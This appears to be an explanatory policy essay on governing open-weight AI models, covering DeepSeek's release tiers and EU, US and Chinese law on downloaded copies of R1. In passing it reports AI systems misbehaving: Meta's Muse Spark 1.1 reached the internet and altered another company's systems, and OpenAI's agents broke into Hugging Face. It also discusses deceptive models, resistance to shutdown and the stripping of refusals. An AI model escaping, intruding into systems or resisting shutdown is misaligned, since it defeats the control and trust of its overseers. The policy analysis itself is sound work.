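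A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after the company has done what it can to reduce it. If DeepSeek cannot show a sufficient margin for an L3 model, it will not publish the weights. It can then delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

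A new ethics committee at DeepSeek approves model releases. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary. The teams that test a model must be independent of those that manage its release, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. DeepSeek also promises to state in each future model card which risks it evaluated and why it published the model. It will review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*.

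DeepSeek presents these measures as a way to keep publishing weights. It still considers open weights good for research, economic innovation and defence, and the policy allows it to count benefits to defenders when it decides whether to release a model.

### An invented model in the three tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model, tests it without filters, and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area. The company has not published such a scale, and all the numbers here are invented.

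| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Strongest closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 75 | 60 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 65 | 80 | 55 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 38 | L1 |

The new model's average score is about 56, compared with 54 for the best open-weight scores and 71 for the best closed ones. DeepSeek classifies each area separately, so the high score for manipulation puts the model under the L3 conditions, even though its average alone would put it well within L2.

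The company would then analyse how close the model comes to its red line for manipulation. It might first train the model to refuse to write propaganda, and test again. If the experts judged the remaining risk to be far enough below the line, they would record their reasons, and the committee could approve publication, provided it was also satisfied about the L2 risk from cyberattacks. If the experts were not convinced, DeepSeek could still offer the model through its API with filters, because API release is assessed separately.

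Now suppose DeepSeek holds the weights back for six months. In that time another company publishes a model that scores 74 for manipulation and 62 for cyberattacks, and the strongest closed models improve as well. DeepSeek's model has not changed, but it now scores below the strongest open-weight model in every area. It is L1 throughout, so the company could publish it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

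### Thresholds that depend on other models

This shift from L3 to L1 follows from the idea of marginal risk and has the same moving baseline problem, because DeepSeek's thresholds rise whenever another developer releases a stronger model. The conditions are strictest for the first company to reach a new level, and they lapse once a competitor without such a policy reaches it.

Relative tiers have a practical advantage because DeepSeek can run the same tests on its own model and on other companies' models this year, whereas nobody has an agreed measure of how much biological knowledge is too much. The red lines are meant to set an absolute limit, but in the published tiers the red-line analysis starts only at L2. If the strongest open-weight model had already crossed a red line, a new model slightly below it would still be L1. Only the ordinary safety assessments could then prevent its release,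 and news accounts of the policy do not explain what a model has to do to fail them.

Concordia AI placed V4 Pro 0813 below the best open-weight models in every area, so if DeepSeek applied the policy to those results, the model would be L1 throughout. It would receive that rating even though it exceeded human baselines on some biology tests and lost at least 40 points of safety performance under jailbreaks. Concordia warns that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk in use.

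Comparing models by ability also leaves out how many people can run them. The smallest distilled versions of R1 were much weaker than R1, so a test of ability would have put them in L1 once R1 was public. But they ran on an ordinary laptop, while R1 needed a server. A small model that comes close to the strongest open-weight model in a dangerous area could add more risk than a slightly stronger one that few people can afford to run.

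The choice of tests can also decide the tier. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 presents the model as competitive with leading American models on a range of benchmarks. CAISI found that it did worse on some tests not in the report, including one for cybersecurity. A model that looks like L3 on one set of tests may therefore look like L2 on another. A company that wanted an easy approval could also make its model look weaker by choosing tests on which it did badly. CAISI guards against such selection by fixing its set of tests before it sees the results, and DeepSeek could do the same.

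### Judgement and internal records

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which covers the period after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria and examined what each framework commits its company to do. DeepSeek's policy commits the company to separate approvals, tests without filters and a committee decision from L2 upwards, but not to a safety margin of a particular size.

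Actualno reports that DeepSeek acknowledges its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. DeepSeek refers to categories of red line in a joint framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Judgement is hard to avoid when the science is this young, and a precise threshold with little evidence behind it could be worse. But without a numerical threshold, two honest committees could reach opposite decisions from the same results, and a committee under commercial pressure could persuade itself that the margin was sufficient.

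Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic, too, to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Unlike DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, Anthropic can restrict or withdraw a closed model if it has judged wrongly.

Most of the committee's members work for the company whose product they are judging, so the criticism of OpenAI's study applies here too. Separating the testers from the release managers helps because it makes it harder for a product team to soften a bad result. An outside test before publication, on the terms Concordia had in November, would be a stronger check, but the reported conditions do not require one.

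Outsiders will also find it hard to check the most important decisions. The record of an L3 margin is internal, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full analysis. Its statement in the model card should at least show which risks the company looked at, which is more than it published with V3.2. The statement will be useful if it includes results, but a sentence confirming only that the model passed would not meet SemiAnalysis's definition of a disclosure.

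### Whether DeepSeek will test for hostile fine-tuning

Testing a model without its filters shows how the weights behave on their own. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), ITHome and ChinaTechNews all describe such tests, but none mentions fine-tuning the model to make it more harmful. DeepSeek may do this internally. If it does not, it will measure only how the model behaves as released and miss what users could make it do by fine-tuning it.

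Hostile fine-tuning could change a model's tier. The invented model scored 38 for loss of control, just under the open-weight reference of 40. If a week of hostile fine-tuning raised its score to 45, it would belong in L2. Ideally, DeepSeek would fine-tune the reference model too, to make the comparison fair. If it lacked the time, it could follow OpenAI and fine-tune only its own model, a cautious approach that would tend to overstate that model's relative risk.

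DeepSeek also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. It reasons that a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so poses a different risk from one that has both the ability and the tendency. That is sensible for an API, where the company controls the model's training. It is a weak reason to publish weights when the concern is deliberate misuse, because a person who wants a deceptive model can train it to deceive. The distinction is more useful for assessing the risk of loss of control. Most people who run an agent do not want it to resist shutdown and will not train it to, so the published model's tendencies still matter to them.

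A worst-case test would cost DeepSeek little compared with training the model, because it already has the hardware, the engineers and the weights. Making a serious attempt and accepting the result would be harder. An L3 margin based on tests of the unmodified weights has to cover the effect of fine-tuning and everything attackers learn later, but if the testers have already fine-tuned the model, the margin only has to cover what they missed.

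### Models that are already public

The policy applies to future releases. DeepSeek published R1 and V4 Pro before the policy existed, so the new committee has no control over the copies people already have.

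## Which rules reach a model that people have already downloaded

A government has more power than a company's committee, but its laws can affect a copy of R1 on a private computer only if they apply to a person or company that controls that copy. That could be the developer, the site that hosts the files, a company that runs the model for customers, a person who alters it, or the end user.

When a model is available only through an API, its provider is responsible for it and can control it. When the US government wanted Claude Fable 5 suspended, it only had to order one company to do it, and that company could comply. By contrast, DeepSeek trained R1 but cannot control the copies people have downloaded, and the people who do control them have few legal duties that concern AI. The governance gap is that no party is both legally responsible for a released model's behaviour and able to control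 it.

### App bans and other companies' copies of R1

On 30 January 2025, ten days after R1's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante (2025), restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies that provide the DeepSeek chatbot. It also opened an investigation. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

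Other governments restricted what their own staff could use. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from a Washington research institute, lists Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among those that kept the app off government devices. NASA and the US Navy told employees not to use DeepSeek. CSIS also lists Italy, but the Italian order protected ordinary users' data rather than banning the app from government devices.

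These measures were mainly about where people's data went. CSIS points out that DeepSeek stores user data in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence agencies. A copy of R1 running on a computer in Canberra need not send DeepSeek anything, so this concern hardly applies to it.

The weights stayed available throughout. NVIDIA and Together ran R1 for their own customers, and Microsoft added it to its Azure cloud service the day before the Italian order. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app. That ban is consistent with offering R1 on Azure, because the app sends users' prompts to DeepSeek, while prompts to R1 on Azure go to Microsoft.

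The bans kept officials' prompts off DeepSeek's servers, at least where staff obeyed. South Korean regulators also got DeepSeek to change its service. The data protection commission had new downloads of the app suspended in February 2025 and later found that DeepSeek had passed users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent. DeepSeek stopped sharing the prompts, and the app returned to Korean app stores at the end of April.

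None of this made R1 harder to jailbreak. CSIS cites R1's weak safeguards and its data handling as reasons to ban DeepSeek under the law Congress passed to deal with TikTok. Such a ban could restrict the app, but copies of the model that people have already downloaded would answer harmful questions as readily as before.

Congress later went further for the Pentagon, banning it from using any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The Pentagon therefore may not use R1 even on its own servers with no connection to China. The ban also binds contractors, although the Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes such as scientific research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

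This rule reaches downloaded weights because the government knows who its contractors are and can end their contracts. It does not apply to other private users, and it becomes harder to apply as people retrain the model. For example, R1 1776 is Perplexity's product, but DeepSeek did most of the training, so lawyers could argue about which company developed it.

### The European Union's open-source exemption

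The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and offers it on the European market under their own name, free or for money. The European Commission (2025) counts uploading a model to a public download site as one way of offering it in its guidelines on the Act. The provider is the company that developed and uploaded the model, not the site. Companies outside Europe have the same duties, so DeepSeek could not escape the Act with the answer it gave in Italy.

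The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four basic duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

The Act exempts some open-source models from its two documentation duties and from the need for a representative. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying, and its weights, architecture and information on how to use it must be public. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

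R1 appears to qualify, because DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence and described its architecture. DeepSeek also sells access through an API, but the Commission allows optional paid services when people can use the model freely without them. The Commission's guidelines also allow proportionate safety terms in a licence, so DeepSeek could have restricted some dangerous uses and still qualified.

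The two distilled models based on Llama are more doubtful. Meta's licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and the Commission gives this sort of limit as an example of what disqualifies a licence.

The exemption makes sense for reducing paperwork, because a published model already reveals much of what the documentation would contain. It is less helpful for control, because it also removes the duty to provide European authorities with a contact inside the EU. Without one, authorities may find it hard to deal with a company that has already denied being subject to European law.

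### Systemic risk and R1's training computation

The exemption ends if a model has what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes such abilities when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

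R1's base training falls below the line. The estimate counts six operations per token for each of the 37 billion active parameters:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold. The Commission suggests this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Entering all 671 billion of R1's parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the threshold, but most of those operations never took place.

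DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 10¹⁰ GPU seconds. For the estimate to be right, each GPU must have averaged 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. This is about a third of an H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is plausible for a large training run.

The legal total also includes later training and the computing used to generate private training data. The stages that turned the base model into R1 used about 5% as many GPU hours as training the base model. If the chips worked at a similar rate, these stages raise the total only to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations.

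A developer using the same design could cross the threshold by training on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as DeepSeek used. The threshold is therefore more likely to apply to R1's successors than to R1. It is a crude measure, because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing. The power to designate models by ability is meant to address this.

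Providers of systemic-risk models must test their models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect these models from theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties apply to open-source models too.

Publication weakens some of these duties more than others. A developer cannot protect weights from theft after publishing them, and it can report an incident involving a private copy only if somebody tells it about the incident. Testing and risk reduction still work if they are done before publication. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges these limits and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

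### What the Commission can enforce in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began, including DeepSeek's R1. The Commission does not expect them to retrain those models if this is impossible or disproportionately difficult.

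Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the AI Omnibus, a package of changes lawmakers made to the Act. It postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The open-source exemption and the 10²⁵ presumption are still in the Act.

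In late August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some dealt with safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48, but the Commission has not named any of them. A request does not mean a company has broken the law.

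The questions about monitoring will be awkward for open-weight developers, which can describe only what happens on their own services.

The European Commission's strongest power, described on its *Article 93* page, is to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. DeepSeek could respond by removing its files from Hugging Face and closing its European service, but it still could not retrieve other people's copies, just as Runway could not retrieve copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

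European officials can at least examine an open-weight model without its developer's help. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing Politico, reported in October 2026 that the EU's research centre was testing Chinese models on its own protected computers and had not negotiated special access with the developers. The EU's cybersecurity agency was also trying out several of them. To test a closed model, both bodies would have needed access from its provider.

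### When a person who alters a model becomes responsible

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model takes over a provider's duties. The Commission considers that this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a practical indication, it treats the modifier as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

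Very few people who alter R1 will come near the threshold of a third of its original training compute. Training R1 took about 2.9 million GPU hours, so the threshold is roughly 980,000. Retraining all of its weights on eighty GPUs for a week would use 13,440 GPU hours, or about 1.4% of the threshold.

The training that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 and R1-Zero greatly improved its mathematical ability. It took about 147,000 GPU hours, 15% of the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider. If another company had done the same training on DeepSeek's base model, the computing test alone would not have made that company responsible for the result.

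Removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of its original training. In the data-filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues, the longest fine-tuning attack would have had to be about 600 times longer to reach that amount. According to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, institutions have materially changed an open-weight model's abilities with fairly small amounts of data.

The threshold is reasonable because thousands of small companies fine-tune models for customer service or translation, and most of them should not have to document their work as if they had built a new model. The Commission expects few modifiers to meet it at present and may change its approach. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A company that made a model much more dangerous with little computing power might still count as its provider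 under the broader test of significant change.

The rules would work better if they treated removing safeguards separately from ordinary fine-tuning. But regulators would then have to measure changes in a model's behaviour, which is harder than counting GPU hours. This distinction also would not help them find someone who had altered a model in private.

The table applies European law to the people and companies that handle R1.

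| Party | Main duties in the EU | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, the developer | Copyright policy and training summary, by August 2027 | Its app, its API and its future models |
| Hugging Face, a download site | No provider's duties for R1, because DeepSeek uploaded it | The files on its own site |
| A company that runs R1 for customers | Rules for AI systems, such as telling people they are talking to a machine | Filters, accounts and records on its own service |
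| A person who alters R1 | No provider's duties below the computing threshold, in most cases | The altered copy, until others download it |
| A private user | Ordinary criminal law, and almost nothing in the AI Act | Everything the copy does on that computer |

A company that runs R1 for customers has both legal duties and control over the model, so it comes closest to closing the gap between the two. However, its duties apply to the product it offers and do not require it to match the safety filter on DeepSeek's own service. The EU AI Act also has a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, meaning finished products rather than models. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that this exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules. A public chatbot would normally be subject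 to the transparency rules, so the exemption would not cover it.

### The United States

American federal policy has mostly favoured publishing weights. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restrictions and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order, which had set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and left decisions about release to developers.

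The US government began reviewing some advanced models before release in 2026, under an officially voluntary programme. Few details are public, but the programme apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies.

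Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the review covers only closed models, publishing the weights would exempt the new version, even though publication is the one step Meta could not reverse.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, lawmakers in Congress proposed requiring developers to build in a way to suspend or shut down their models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The developer of an open-weight model could shut down only the copies it runs, so a law requiring it to be able to stop every copy would make publishing the weights illegal. A 2024 California bill avoided this problem by limiting its shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's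 control, but the governor vetoed it.

Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would ban imports of AI technology from China. Critics argued that it could make downloading R1 a crime. The ban would then apply to users themselves, but to enforce it the government would have to find out what people had on their computers. The bill would also punish researchers and businesses for having a file that is harmless in most people's hands. American companies were still widely using Chinese open models in August 2026.

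California passed a narrower law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts further duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and describe their risk assessments when they release a model. R1 used about a thirtieth of the computing needed to fall under the law. Even above the threshold, the law mainly governs developers' own conduct and does not give them control over downloaded copies.

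### China

China's detailed AI rules mostly cover services offered to the public. The main regulation, from 2023, applies to services based on either open or closed models and deals largely with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* notes that users have few specific duties. One exception, in force since September 2025, is that they must label AI-generated material they publish online.

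These rules affect R1 when a company offers it to the Chinese public. They have little effect on a copy in Brazil or Germany, or on a copy in China that only its owner uses. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose version 3.0 appeared in September 2026, is non-binding guidance for developers and other organisations.

Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could use legal or other means to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and users abroad, and put pressure on the prices of American competitors.

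In a speech in July 2026, one day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and called for better measures against loss of control. Webster sees a tension between these aims that the government has not yet resolved. The Wire China wrote at the time that open-weight models had suited both the industry and the government, but that limits might now be necessary.

Webster does not expect fear of dissidents to cause a crackdown. People in China have to pass identity checks to get online and reach a large audience, and the state can watch what they post. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen seems a more likely cause. Even then, officials might order developers to remove dangerous training data, as some companies have already done with data on hacking, and still let them publish their models.

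Chinese officials may also believe they have time to react. Their companies' models trail the American ones by roughly six months, so new dangers should appear in the United States first. This is a reasonable basis for decisions about future models, but it does not help with a model that is already public, because someone may discover a dangerous use for it months after release.

China's proposed ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure would be a more direct limit. If the ban covered weights, a company could not offer them on a site open to foreign users, although it might still serve customers in China. Foreigners would keep any models they had already downloaded.

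### Duties before release

Developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them, so many proposals would put more duties on developers before release. MacCarthy wants the government to require risk assessments for both open and closed models, and to ban dangerous models that fail them.

Rules that require such tests should specify a worst-case test, in which easily removed refusals do not improve the result. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the common objection that the tests are pointless because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also undo the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. That reply is only partly convincing, because the provider of a closed model can end a fine-tuning service after discovering misuse.

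Such a duty could seriously burden a university or a small company, so lawmakers would need a threshold, and any threshold leaves out some models. R1 was below both the European and the Californian thresholds. A rule based on measured ability would be more accurate than one based on computing power, but developers would have to test their models to find out whether the rule applied to them.

No country can impose the duty on everyone. MacCarthy suggests making compliance a condition of access to the American market and seeking an agreement with China. The United States and China already cooperate against child abuse networks and online fraud centres. An agreement would matter a great deal because American and Chinese companies develop most of the strongest models. But compliance would be hard to verify, and either government might suspect the other of using safety rules to slow down its rival's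 industry.

### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary*, from a Brussels research organisation, proposes that each stage of a release depend on how well the developer has demonstrated the model's safety. For example, approved researchers might receive the weights before the public does.

At the intermediate stage, where only approved users can download the model, any of them can leak the files. The developer does at least know who originally received them. The EU's guidelines allow some checks on users even under an open-source licence, as long as the checks do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country.

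A voluntary system also depends on the least careful developer. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Binding rules could prevent this within one country, but they would give officials the power to decide which models the public may have. Supporters of open weights have good reason to worry about that power, because a government could use it to protect established companies or suppress political speech.

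### Download sites and cloud companies

Governments could also act through the companies that distribute and run models. MacCarthy argues that people need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights of a strong model, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it. A ban on a dangerous model could bind these companies and make the model unattractive to ordinary users and businesses.

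The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop legitimate American users while criminals abroad downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. MacCarthy also mentions copyright, which is a closer comparison because files are easy to copy. Enforcement has not ended illegal copying, but it has removed much of it from the most convenient sites.

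Such a ban would work better for large models. Many people would have to rent hardware from a cloud company to run the full R1, but they could run a small distilled version on a laptop.

Cloud companies would also need to know which models their customers were running. They could check files against a list of hashes, but any change to the weights produces a new hash. Closer inspection would mean examining work that customers want to keep confidential.

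A narrower duty seems more promising. Download sites could remove models whose publishers advertise them for fraud or malware, and act against accounts that keep uploading them. This would leave most altered models available, including those used for security research. It would reduce casual misuse but do little to stop a skilled group that already has the files.

### Liability for people who alter or misuse models

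Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot stop someone from removing its refusals or using it to commit fraud. Making that person liable assigns responsibility to whoever made the decision and leaves developers free to publish models. Fraud and computer intrusion are already crimes in most countries, whichever tools the criminal uses.

Liability works only if investigators can find the person responsible. Someone who runs a model privately leaves few records of the prompts, and several people may have altered the model in turn. A court would have to decide whether the harm came from the original training, a later change or the final user's instructions. Licence terms are even harder to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* mentions reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

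Lawmakers should also distinguish altering a model from harming someone with it. Perplexity removed political refusals from R1, and a general rule against removing safeguards might have made that illegal. A rule limited to people who knowingly supply a model for a crime would avoid this problem, though prosecutors would have to prove what the supplier knew.

Even a well-written rule applies only after something has gone wrong. The prospect of a lawsuit may influence a company that sells an altered model, but it will hardly deter someone planning mass murder, and no defendant could pay for the damage of a pandemic.

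### Stronger defences in society

Governments and companies can also make attacks harder, whichever model the attacker uses, by repairing software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, training staff to recognise fraud and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. *Beyond the Binary* recommends investing in these defences alongside controls on release. They protect people from attackers who use copies of R1 that no regulator knows about, closed models or no AI at all.

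Defences improve slowly and unevenly, especially in hospitals and vaccine production. If attackers gain new abilities with every release, defenders have to keep improving just to maintain the same level of protection.

The developer and its users receive most of the benefit of a release, while hospitals, schools and local governments pay for much of the extra protection. A government could cover those costs through taxes or charge developers for some. Charging developers would be difficult when the model is free, because the company may earn nothing from the copies and cannot reliably count their users.
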